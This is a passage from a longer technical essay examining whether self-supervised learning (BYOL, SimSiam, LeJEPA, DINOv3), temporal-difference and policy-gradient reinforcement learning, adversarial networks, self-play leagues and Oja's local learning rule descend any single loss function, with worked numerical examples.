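Grill and colleagues wanted to do without these comparisons. They first froze a network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its outputs. The frozen network could not collapse, because it never changed. To compare the two networks, they fitted a linear classifier to each one's representations of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The random network scored 1.4% and the trained network scored 18.8%. Since predicting a poor target had produced a better network, that network could serve as the next target.

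Their method, BYOL, does this continuously. An online network with weights θ encodes one view. A small additional network, the predictor, then uses this representation to guess how a target network with weights ξ will represent the other view. The loss is

2 − 2 cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the guess and the target. It is 0 if they point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions. With a stop-gradient on the target, a gradient step changes only the online network and its predictor. The target network then moves a little towards the online one:

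ξ ← 0.996ξ + 0.004θ.

At this rate, the influence of old weights halves about every 173 steps, and the averaging slows further as training goes on. After training, the designers keep only the online encoder.

BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a standard 50-layer network and 79.6% with a larger one, a record at the time on this kind of test for models pretrained without labels.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that the averaging was optional. In their method, SimSiam, the online encoder also produces the target, again with a stop-gradient. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy after 100 passes through the images. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to its lowest possible value, but the encoder became useless, with accuracy at chance level (0.1%).

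### Why no function has these slopes

Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL does not perform gradient descent on any loss over θ and ξ together. Five years later, Ponce and colleagues used the symmetry test to prove a result of this kind.

The encoder also produces the target, so changing the encoder's weights moves the target and alters the predictor's next update. The encoder's own update leaves out this movement because the stop-gradient treats the target as fixed. The encoder's effect on the predictor's update therefore contains a term that is missing from the predictor's effect on the encoder's update.

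A model with two parameters makes the mismatch visible. Let each view be a single number, x or y. The encoder multiplies it by a, and the predictor multiplies the result by b. The prediction is then bax and the target is ay. Write ρ for the average of x², τ for the average of xy and λ for the strength of weight decay. The written loss is

½ · average of (bax − ay)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²),

and the stop-gradient rule has the update field

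(ρab² − τab + λa, ρa²b − τa² + λb).

The effect of b on the update for a is 2ρab − τa, while the effect of a on the update for b is 2ρab − 2τa. They differ by τa. With ρ = 3, τ = 2 and a = b = 0.6, the effects are 0.96 and −0.24. Because the signs are opposite, no fixed change of units can make them equal.

Updates with an averaged target are not the gradient of any function either. Suppose a separate number c replaces a in the target and moves towards a at rate κ. The effect of c on the update for a is −τb, and the effect of a on the update for c is −κ. These effects would have to be equal for every value of b if the updates were a gradient, and they cannot be.

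The general proof assumes a squared loss, smooth networks whose last layers are linear, and a target network with the same weights as the encoder. The last condition always holds in SimSiam, and it holds in BYOL wherever training stops changing the weights. The mismatch could cancel out for some special datasets, but Ponce and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to the data would bring it back.

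### A case small enough to solve

The two-parameter model also shows why following the true gradient fails. Both the prediction and the target are proportional to a, so the error is too, and shrinking a always reduces the loss. Under continuous gradient descent, a shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, it falls below 1% of its starting value within 50 units of time, whatever the data. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) had proved a similar result for linear networks under extra assumptions, which Ponce and colleagues removed.

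The stop-gradient rule can come to rest elsewhere. Setting both of its updates to zero gives, besides a = b = 0, solutions at which the size of a is

(|τ| ± √(τ² − 4ρλ)) / 2ρ.

For ρ = 3, τ = 2 and λ = 0.1, these sizes are 0.054 and 0.61. Ponce and colleagues analyse a slightly larger model, in which the encoder turns each number into a point in the plane and the predictor is a 2 × 2 matrix. Its solutions form two circles with these radii. The outer circle is stable, so training that starts close to it ends on it. The inner circle is unstable, so a small disturbance can send training to the outer circle or towards zero.

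The written loss can rise throughout training as the model approaches the useful solution. If x² and y² both average 3 and the two-parameter model starts at a = b = 0.3, the loss starts at 0.10. The stop-gradient rule then increases both parameters until they reach 0.61, where the loss is 0.35, although collapse would have given a loss of zero.

A Lyapunov function exists even here. The stop-gradient rule steadily shrinks the difference a² − b² towards zero, so the square of that difference falls whenever a² and b² differ. But the square is zero at both the useful solution and the collapsed one, so its fall does not show whether the encoder has learned anything.

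Training in the linear model can still collapse even when a nonzero solution is stable, though less often with an averaged target. Ponce and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of the larger model with random starting points and random values of ρ, τ and λ. The stop-gradient rule reached the outer circle in 82.0% of trials and the averaged target in 92.8%. The rest collapsed. Fewer than half of such random draws allow any solution other than zero, so these percentages presumably count only the draws that do.

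### Three hundred thousand steps on video

Ponce and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this by training video models with the code of V-JEPA, a Meta system that predicts the representations of hidden parts of a clip. They ran both rules for 300,000 steps on recordings of human actions and regularly measured how well a classifier could identify the actions from the representations.

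The written loss was lowest early in training and higher later, but accuracy still rose at first. Accuracy fell again late in the run with the plain stop-gradient and levelled off with an averaged target. The parameter updates did not shrink towards zero under either rule.

Accuracy rose after the loss had passed its lowest point, which means that the written loss was a poor measure of what the network was learning. The fact that the parameters kept moving is weaker evidence, because the learning rate was constant and, as Lipton found, the weights of ordinary networks also keep moving after their loss has levelled off. The runs also used absolute errors instead of the squared errors that the theorem assumes, so they illustrate the theorem but are not an exact test of it.

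### Losses that rule out collapse

Designers can instead write a loss that collapse does not minimise. Suppose an encoder multiplies its input by a, the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the average squared difference between two views is 0.25. Matching the views costs 0.25a², which is lowest at a = 0. Adding a penalty of (|a| − 1)², which asks the outputs to keep a standard deviation of 1, gives

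0.25a² + (|a| − 1)².

Collapse now costs 1, while the minimum, at |a| = 0.8, costs only 0.2. Ordinary gradient descent is safe on this loss.

VICReg and Barlow Twins, two methods from 2021, extend this idea to many dimensions. VICReg penalises features that vary too little across images and pairs of features that vary together. Barlow Twins pushes the correlation between matching features of the two views towards 1 and the correlation between different features towards 0. Ponce and colleagues say that such methods often did worse than those with a stop-gradient and had not yet succeeded on action recognition in video.

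Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, constrain the whole distribution of the representations. Their loss is

(1 − w) · matching loss + w · SIGReg,

with w = 0.05 as the recommended setting. SIGReg projects the representations onto many random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts every value at one point, which is nothing like a bell curve. The directions change at every step, so a few hundred at a time are enough to cover the space well over a whole run.

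LeJEPA again uses scalarisation, and its gradient passes the symmetry test. It uses no stop-gradient, predictor or averaged target, yet it trained stably with up to 1.8 billion parameters and reached 79% on ImageNet with a large transformer. BYOL had reached 79.6% five years earlier with its larger network, so LeJEPA improves simplicity more than accuracy.

Lower values of LeJEPA's loss also went with higher later accuracy. Across many training settings, the rank correlation between the two was about 85% in magnitude, and it rose to nearly 99% after a correction for the choice of w. According to Balestriero and LeCun, the losses of earlier models of this family correlate poorly with accuracy and may not even fall steadily, so engineers who train those models have to check progress with labelled images.

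The most direct comparison is with I-JEPA, an image model that uses an averaged target. The table shows average accuracy on eight other image datasets, using one, ten or all of the labelled examples per category. STOP is an addition to I-JEPA that makes the positions of the hidden parts uncertain.

| Model | Parameters | Passes through ImageNet | One example | Ten examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
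| LeJEPA, transformer | 304 million | 100 | 29.6% | 61.0% | 79.5% |
| LeJEPA, convolutional | 660 million | 100 | 31.6% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| I-JEPA | 632 million | 300 | 30.2% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA with STOP | 632 million | 300 | 32.1% | 62.9% | 80.7% |

Each LeJEPA model scores below I-JEPA in one column, and I-JEPA with STOP has the best average in all three, although Balestriero and LeCun write that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA. LeJEPA scored nearly as well with a third of the passes and, for the transformer, half the parameters.

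The theory behind LeJEPA has since been disputed. Balestriero and LeCun prove that a bell-shaped distribution, spread equally in all directions, is best for unknown later tasks. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that SIGReg does not achieve this distribution in practice and that the matching loss conflicts with it. Their own penalty, which constrains the lengths and directions of the representations separately, matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes. LeJEPA may therefore work for reasons other than those its designers gave, but the improved method still has an explicit loss.

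### The largest vision models

Meta's largest published vision models still use the averaged target. In the DINO series, a student network is trained by gradient descent to match a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Siméoni and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that the latest version beats specialised systems on a broad range of visual tasks without further training of the network itself. *UltraBench 2* (2026), an evaluation of vision models on ultrasound scans, lists DINOv3 as having 7 billion parameters and 1.689 billion training images.

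V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, was trained with an averaged target on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

These models have shown more breadth than LeJEPA so far, but the comparison is little help in judging the training rules because the training data differed so much. Balestriero and LeCun trained their largest models on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and DINOv3 had over a thousand times as many. Differences in data can also favour LeJEPA. Small LeJEPA models trained on only 11,000 photographs of galaxies did better on such images than DINOv3's general-purpose representations.

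DINOv3 also suffered a partial form of collapse. When large models were trained for a long time, their representations of different patches of an image gradually became too similar. Siméoni and colleagues added a loss, called Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the teacher. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026), a study of street-level images, notes that this loss can repair the damage after about a million steps. The decline resembles the late fall in accuracy in the video experiment. Nobody has shown that the lack of a potential function causes either problem, but designers have less warning of such problems when the loss doesn't track quality.

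### What the missing function contributes

Without its predictor, SimSiam again follows the gradient of a potential function. Each view serves in turn as the target, so the two stop-gradient updates add up to exactly half the true gradient of the matching loss. Training then collapses, and Chen and He measured an accuracy of 0.1%.

Something similar happens with an averaged target. In the small model, fixing b at 1 leaves cross-effects of −τ and −κ. If τ is positive, these constants have the same sign, so a change of units makes them equal. The rule then descends an ordinary function, whose only minimum is at zero if the views differ enough that ρ is greater than τ. *Run Away From Your Teacher* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2020) removed the predictor from BYOL and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The resulting network scored 20.9%, compared with 42.7% for an untrained network.

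One of Chen and He's experiments counts against the explanation these cases suggest, that the asymmetry itself prevents collapse. They removed the predictor and stored a separate target for each image. Each time an image came up, they replaced its target with 80% of the old target plus 20% of the network's current output. Apart from the scaling of the outputs, this update is a gradient step on the squared distance between target and output. The network's own step lowers the same distance, so the whole process descends one function of the weights and the stored targets. Collapse would still minimise that function, yet the network reached 55.0% accuracy.

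Chen and He suggest that the starting point matters. A random network gives different outputs for different images, so the stored targets begin far apart, and training may never reach a constant output. They call this an open question. The low score also does not rule out that stored targets only delay collapse.

Shi and colleagues tried to explain BYOL with an explicit loss that brings two views together while pushing the network away from the average of its own past versions. They prove that this is equivalent to BYOL under certain conditions. With a linear predictor, the two methods had nearly equal accuracy (67.55% and 67.64%). But the average changes throughout training, so this loss is not a fixed function either. The loss also fails without a predictor, and their explanation does not account for this.

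The predictor does not have to learn by gradient descent. Tian and colleagues calculated its weights directly from statistics of its inputs and reached 72.4% on ImageNet, against 72.5% for BYOL's usual predictor after equally long training. An averaged target can also help for reasons unrelated to collapse. Balestriero and LeCun found that it slightly improved LeJEPA's transformers, and they point out that averaging weights helps in supervised learning too.

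The lack of a potential function is thus useful when the written loss rewards collapse, but it is not necessary for learning good visual representations, since LeJEPA learns them by descending an explicit loss. It seems to be a by-product of one way of blocking gradients through the target. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 are evidence that a network can acquire broad visual skills without descending any fixed function. They still use a written objective, because at every step a formula chosen by people measures the distance between a prediction and its target.

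## Do reinforcement learning and adversarial training minimise a single function?

Reinforcement learning used a version of the stop-gradient decades before BYOL. An agent that learns from rewards usually has to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, trains this estimate partly on the agent's own later estimates. Adversarial training and self-play depart from the standard picture in another way, because several networks each follow their own gradient and keep changing one another's task.

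### Learning a guess from a later guess

The value V(s) of a state s is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on. A patient designer could wait for each episode to end, add up the rewards and train V(s) to predict the total. TD learning instead updates the estimate after every step. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the target is r + γV(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

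where α is the learning rate. If V(s) = 5, V(s′) = 6, r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 6.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises V(s) to 5.14.

When a network computes V, changing its weights to adjust V(s) also changes V(s′), but the TD update ignores the change in V(s′). *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) describes each update as taking a gradient step on the squared gap between V(s) and a frozen target, then updating the target with the new weights. The paper also explains that designers don't use the full gradient because, when the next state is partly random, an unbiased estimate needs two independent draws of the next state from the same starting point, and an agent in the world normally gets only one.

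The symmetry test is easy to apply to an agent that goes round three states for ever, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and stores a separate value for each. Apart from a constant factor, its update field is

(v₁ − r₁ − γv₂, v₂ − r₂ − γv₃, v₃ − r₃ − γv₁).

With γ = 0.9, raising v₂ by one unit changes the first entry by −0.9, but raising v₁ by one unit doesn't change the second entry, because the target for state 2 depends only on state 3. The field therefore fails the test, and as with PCGrad, no change of units can make it pass. Karmakar (2020), in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*, gives the general form of this argument for linear predictors.

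The asymmetry arises because the agent moves between states in only one direction. Ollivier (2018) proves in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* that TD follows an exact gradient if the agent passes from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s, even when V is a neural network. If the agent in the three-state example moved either way with equal probability, the target for state 1 would use the average of v₂ and v₃, and every cross-effect would be −0.45. Ollivier calls the condition quite restrictive, since it requires that the agent can undo any move. Someone wandering about a building can retrace their steps, but the condition rules out games like chess, where captures are permanent.

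### Why TD learning converges anyway

With a linear predictor, small enough steps and data from the policy under evaluation, TD converges even where its updates are not a gradient. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, offer the clearest explanation. Write e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the errors in the three values. For the one-way cycle, the function they construct is, apart from a constant factor,

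f = e₁² + e₂² + e₃² − γ(e₁e₂ + e₂e₃ + e₃e₁).

Half the function's slope with respect to e₁ is e₁ − 0.45e₂ − 0.45e₃, while the corresponding component of the TD field is e₁ − 0.9e₂. The gradient splits the 0.9 weight equally between the two neighbouring states, while TD puts all of it on the next state.

Suppose the errors are (1, 2, 0). The TD field is (−0.8, 2, −0.9) and half the gradient of f is (0.1, 1.55, −1.35). They point in quite different directions, and a TD step even increases the error in state 1. But the dot product of either one with the errors is 3.2, so the squared distance from the correct values falls equally fast under both. Liu and Olshevsky call such a field a splitting of the gradient and prove that the linear TD field is always one, which lets them reuse convergence proofs for gradient descent with almost no changes. The squared distance from TD's solution is therefore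 a Lyapunov function, as it was for the spiral in two parameters.

Another reply gives TD an objective after the fact, the projected Bellman error. A linear predictor cannot represent every set of values, so Karmakar defines this error using the representable values closest to the TD targets for all states. The error is the squared distance between those values and the current ones. TD's solution brings it to zero, and researchers have since built algorithms that descend it, such as GTD2 and TDC. TD reaches the same solution without descending the error, so the error describes linear TD's solution well but not its learning process.

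The requirement about the data matters a great deal. *TD Convergence* (2023) revisits a small example in which a single weight θ gives one state the value θ and its successor the value 2θ. With no rewards, the right answer is θ = 0. If the agent updates only at the first state, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, then

θ ← θ + 0.1(0.9·2θ − θ) = 1.08θ.

A hundred updates take θ from 1 to about 2,200, because each update raises the first value towards its target but raises the target by more. If the second state always ended the episode and the agent updated there just as often, those updates would pull θ towards zero five times as strongly as the first state's updates push it up, and θ would shrink.

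### Deep Q-learning without a potential function

Q-learning stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and updates it towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. It learns about the best available policy from data that a more exploratory policy gathered. Deep Q-learning meets neither of the conditions under which TD is guaranteed to converge, since its data come from a different policy and its predictor is a neural network.

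DeepMind nonetheless used it to learn Atari games from screen images in 2013. The system drew random batches of past experience from a store called a replay buffer. A 2015 version added a target network, an old copy of the weights that supplies the targets and is replaced at intervals. Between replacements, training performs gradient descent on an ordinary loss, but each replacement changes that loss. Lee and He proved that training with slowly changing targets converges for linear predictors, but described the theory of the deep version as largely open.

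Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, showed that the frozen copy is unnecessary. Because TD updates are not the gradient of any objective, they use a different test instead of analysing a loss. A small move of the parameters in any direction must change the expected update in a way that opposes the move. Any rotation cancels out of this test, so the spiral field passes it. If a field passes everywhere, small enough steps bring the parameters closer to a solution on average. They prove that a wide enough network passes if it has layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer to a standard mean and spread, and a modest penalty on large weights.

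Their algorithm, PQN, uses no target network or large replay buffer. It reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games and fell short mainly in games that require difficult exploration. It matched the median score of Rainbow, a more elaborate variant of deep Q-learning that takes about three days per game, and trained roughly fifty times as fast. Except on one problem designed to make TD diverge, the experiments used normalisation without the penalty on weights, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

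Updates with no potential function can evidently produce skilled play, even without a frozen target to stand in for one. But PQN trained a separate network for each game, so this is weaker evidence about general capability than DINOv3's breadth. The designers also stated their goal explicitly as the discounted return and derived the targets from it.

### The missing discount

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After an action, the usual update multiplies the slope of its log-probability by the discounted rewards that followed. The exact gradient of the discounted return also multiplies the update for time step t by γᵗ, because later steps in the episode count for less. With γ = 0.99, this factor would give an action at step 500 less than 1% of the first action's weight.

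Programs commonly leave out this outer factor. Nota and Thomas checked eight well-known algorithms and found that all of them left it out, although only one of the eight papers mentioned the omission. Two of the papers wrongly presented the shortened expression as the gradient of their objective.

Their counterexample needs two decisions. With probability p₁ the agent carries on, and otherwise the episode ends without a reward. If it carries on, it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Each probability has its own parameter, with pᵢ = σ(θᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)). The shortcut gives the expected update

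(γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The first entry contains γ because the reward comes one step after the first decision. The second does not, because the program has dropped the outer factor. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, σ is 0.5 and σ′ is 0.25.

| Update rule | Update | Effect of θ₂ on first entry | Effect of θ₁ on second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, γ = 0.9 | (0.1125, 0.125) | 0.05625 | 0.0625 |
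| Exact gradient, γ = 0.9 | (0.1125, 0.1125) | 0.05625 | 0.05625 |
| No discounting, γ = 1 | (0.125, 0.125) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Whenever γ is below 1, the two effects differ at every setting of the parameters, so the shortcut is not the gradient of any function here. But the failure is mild, because the effects always differ by the same factor of 0.9, and a slightly higher learning rate for θ₁ would restore the symmetry. The parameters don't rotate, and every small training step raises the chance of the reward, p₁p₂. If Adam's rescaling is compatible with the ordinary picture of training, this example hardly counts against it.

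Nota and Thomas give a more alarming example, in which a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B at every decision. At the first decision, A earns 1 and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 and then leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 and then leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A earns the most in total. It is also best for an agent with γ = 0, whose discounted return is only the first reward.

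With γ = 0, the shortcut uses only each decision's immediate reward but weights all decisions equally. A's immediate reward is 2 higher than B's at the first decision and 4 lower at the second. The expected update is −2p(1 − p), which is negative for 0 < p < 1, so training drives p towards zero and the agent ends up always choosing B. Its total reward approaches −99 and its discounted return approaches −1, both the lowest possible.

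Yet this update does have a potential function, because any smooth field with one parameter has one. Training increases −2p, which is not the intended objective. The disastrous update is therefore gradient ascent, even though the harmless example fails the symmetry test. Nota and Thomas add that discount factors of 0.99 or higher can produce similar failures in long tasks.

According to *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022), the shortcut differs from the gradient of the undiscounted return by at most an amount proportional to 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If designers raise γ slowly towards 1 while lowering the learning rate, the method regains the usual guarantees for gradient ascent on the undiscounted return. Nota acknowledges that standard networks rarely meet one of the smoothness assumptions behind this proof.

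In October 2026 Nota and Thomas revised their paper, correcting details and stating its limits. The proof covers updates that add up the contributions of a whole episode, using data from the current policy, but not every algorithm that omits the outer factor. PPO, a widely used method, collects a batch of experience and then runs gradient ascent on an ordinary function defined on that batch. The proof allows this, but the function changes with each new batch.

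### Do language models discount?

The problem disappears when there is no discounting (γ = 1), as is usual in reinforcement learning on language models. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. OpenAI also used no discount when it trained InstructGPT with PPO in 2022. The developers of the strongest commercial models seldom publish such settings, and they may well discount in tasks where an agent works for hours.

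By contrast, the distillation stage of Instella-MoE uses token-by-token advantages, which amount to a discount factor of zero without the outer factor. Suppose the two decisions above are tokens, the student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher would give the second 0.9. Raising θ₁ makes the second token come up more often, which increases the expected update for θ₂ at a rate of 0.14, but changing θ₂ does not affect the update for θ₁. Because one effect is zero and the other is not, there is again no potential function in any units, although in this example the student's probabilities for both tokens still move steadily towards the teacher's.

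The final training stage of a recent language model with fairly broad abilities thus used updates that do not in general follow the gradient of any function. However, the model's abilities came mostly from earlier training, and this stage added little to them. Every advantage value used in the stage also came from a written formula.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consist of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. In the basic version, a single formula measures how well the discriminator tells real images from generated ones. The discriminator's updates raise this score and the generator's updates lower it.

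The simplest case is the circling game from the first section, with the score f(x, y) = xy, which one player lowers through x and the other raises through y. At its centre, (0, 0), is an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by moving alone. In real steps of size η, taken simultaneously,

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx,

and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² each time. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and leaves the players 37% further from the equilibrium than before. Taking turns, so that y responds to the new x, stops the outward drift but does not bring them closer. They then stay on the ellipse where x² + y² − 0.1xy keeps its starting value.

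A defender of the standard picture can reply that the generator would descend a function if the discriminator learned its best response before every generator step. For instance, if y is limited to values between −1 and 1, the best y is 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of x, and the first player lowers |x|. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that, against a perfect discriminator, the generator reduces a measure of the difference between generated and real images. But perfecting the discriminator before every generator step would be slow and could leave the generator with almost no slope to follow, so designers switch between training the two after one or a few steps.

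*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives a general way to see how much of a game is rotation. It arranges the effects of the parameters on one another's updates in a square table, then splits the table into two parts. The symmetric part is the average of the table and its mirror image across the diagonal. The remainder is antisymmetric, meaning its entry for i and j is minus its entry for j and i. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is called a potential game, and all the players together descend one function. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the players go round while some quantity stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. The game xy is of this second kind, but most games have both parts.

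Opposed losses don't always cause rotation. If one player chooses x to lower x² + y² and the other chooses y to lower −(x² + y²), their losses sum to zero. But the field formed by each player's gradient in its own variable is (2x, −2y), which has no rotation because it is the gradient of a single function, x² − y².

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that rotation can keep training from settling or force designers to use tiny learning rates. Without a single objective, there is also no number that reliably measures progress, and they did not think the standard score for generated images could replace looking at samples.

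Their remedy adds a correction calculated from the antisymmetric part. In the game xy, the correction is (x, y). Adding twice the correction to the rotation (y, −x) gives (2x + y, −x + 2y), the spiral field from the two-parameter example. The players now converge, although the field still has no potential function. In a small test with adversarial networks, simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, but the corrected updates converged quickly.

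Adversarial networks produced the first convincing photographs of people who do not exist. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images by minimising an ordinary loss, have since replaced them in most image generators, but many of these generators still use a discriminator to train the part that compresses images. Networks first learned to produce convincing faces through an adversarial game, and minimising a single function later worked at least as well for realistic images.

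### Self-play and the league

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. The reward can be simple, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the strategy that earns it changes as the opponent changes. An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by finding the best reply to its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, even though each version beats the one before.

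Ratings can't show that agents beat each other in a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.75. Each agent wins half its games, so a rating based on average results gives them equal scores. The table of log-odds has entries of 1.1 and −1.1 in mirrored places, and Balduzzi and colleagues use it to illustrate an antisymmetric table.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, a 2019 paper by Balduzzi and other DeepMind researchers, splits the expected result of a match between agents v and w into a difference in strength, s(v) − s(w), and a cyclic part that averages to zero over all opponents. If the cyclic part is zero everywhere, an agent that improves against its current copy also increases s, even if nobody has written s down. Chess and Go seem close enough to this case for self-play to work, since DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned both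 by playing against its latest version.

One of their examples is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point in the plane, and the result of v against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Self-play moves v in the direction (v₂, −v₁), which is another rotation. Starting at (1, 0), the agent travels clockwise, and each new version beats the one just before it. Against its original self, it wins by 1 after a quarter turn, draws after a half turn, and loses by 1 after three quarters. The training reward does not show this, because the agent is always improving against its current opponent.

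The paper describes such games as lacking a clear objective, since it is unclear which opponents an agent should get better at beating. It proposes training a population instead of one agent. New agents learn mainly from opponents they can already beat, which encourages each to specialise. In two games about dividing resources between battlefields, this method produced stronger populations than ordinary self-play. XLand's designers later faced a related difficulty in measuring progress across games whose scores could not be compared.

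AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, applied the idea on a large scale. Its agents first learned to imitate human games and then entered a league of current players and frozen past versions. The main agents, one for each of the game's three races, spent 35% of their matches in self-play and most of the rest against past players, more often against those that often beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to expose weaknesses, some by playing the current main agents and others by playing the whole league. The designers periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for new weaknesses.

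After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players, and the main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. A pool of old opponents counters cycling because each new version must keep beating the strategies that earlier versions had learned to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy does better than a draw on average against an equal mixture of all three moves. But the pool grew throughout training and the matchmaking changed with the results, so there was no fixed function that all the league's agents maximised.

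AlphaStar is strong evidence that a complex skill need not come from gradient descent on one fixed function. It is not evidence against the claim that someone has to write an objective, because its designers rewarded every agent for winning and also rewarded the main agents for following human strategies. It provides little evidence about general capability, since its agents could play only StarCraft II.

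## Can a network learn without a loss for the whole network?

The agents in AlphaStar's league had no fixed common objective, but backpropagation still carried an error from each agent's output to all of its connections. Some learning methods do without this signal and update each connection, or each block of layers, using only nearby information.

### How one error reaches every connection

Take a chain of three connections with weights a, b and c. An input x passes through all of them, so the output is cbax. If the target is y and the loss is ½(cbax − y)², the slope for the first weight is

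(cbax − y)·c·b·x.

With x = 1, a = 0.5, b = 2, c = 3 and y = 2, the output is 3 and the error is 1. The slopes are 6 for a, 1.5 for b and 1 for c. Backpropagation finds them by passing the error back through c and then b. The change to a therefore depends on the final error and on every later weight.

A local learning rule changes a connection's weight using only its input, its current weight and the activity of the unit it feeds. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) explains why many researchers doubt that brains use backpropagation. The feedback connections would need the same weights as the forward ones, and they would have to carry errors without affecting the neurons' ordinary activity. Engineers also have a reason to look for alternatives, since with backpropagation each layer must keep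 its activity in memory until the error comes back through all the layers above it.

### Oja's rule

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when it repeatedly helps to make the next cell fire. For an input u and an output z, the simplest version adds ηzu to the weight w. This makes the weights grow to infinity, as *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes. In 1982 Erkki Oja added a correction:

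w ← w + η(zu − z²w).

The new term shrinks each weight, faster when the output is large. *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) explains that it follows from requiring the length of the weight vector to stay constant. Suppose a unit has weights 0.6 and 0.8 and receives inputs 1 and 0.5, so its output is 1. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.64 and 0.77.

Now let the two inputs vary independently around zero, with variances of 2 and 1, and call the weights x and y. The average of z² is 2x² + y², and the average update is η times

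(2x − (2x² + y²)x, y − (2x² + y²)y).

Raising y changes the first entry at a rate of −2xy, while raising x changes the second at a rate of −4xy. These rates differ, so the rule fails the symmetry test. Hebb's uncorrected rule passes because its average update, (2x, y), is the gradient of x² + y²/2. But that function has no maximum, so the weights keep growing.

Oja's rule does settle. It lengthens the weight vector (x, y) if x² + y² is below 1 and shortens it if x² + y² is above 1. On the circle x² + y² = 1, the average update points along the circle, in the direction that raises the output's variance, 2x² + y². For example, one average step from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.638, 0.771) raises the variance from 1.36 to 1.41. Training ends at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), where the output depends only on the input that varies more. With many inputs, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation,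 Learning, and Optimization* (2026), the averaged rule finds the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

The failed symmetry test means little here. One cross-effect is always twice the other, so doubling the learning rate for x makes them equal, and the rule then climbs

2x² + y²/2 − (x² + y²/2)².

The original rule also increases this function, except at the rule's fixed points. The right change of units depends on the variances of the inputs, but running the rule doesn't require knowing them.

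Oja obtained the rule by correcting Hebb's, and other researchers later derived it from an objective. *Normative framework for deriving neural networks with multi-compartmental neurons and non-Hebbian plasticity* (2023) cites a derivation from reconstruction error, the squared distance between the inputs and their reconstruction from the output. On the circle, this error is 3 minus the output's variance, so the weights that minimize the error also maximize the variance. *Hebbian-Descent* (2019) describes a similar argument from 1994 for non-linear units, which did not include a proof of convergence.

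The objective also depends on biological details. *Hebbian Inspecificity in the Oja Model* (2008) studies what happens when chemicals that strengthen one synapse (a connection between neurons) leak to its neighbours. If a tenth of each Hebbian change in the example went to the other connection, the weights would still settle, but about 12 degrees from the direction of greatest variance.

### A separate loss for each block

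Oja's unit finds only one direction in its data, but a deep network needs layers that build on one another. One way to train such layers locally is to divide the network into blocks, give each block its own loss, and put a stop-gradient between blocks.

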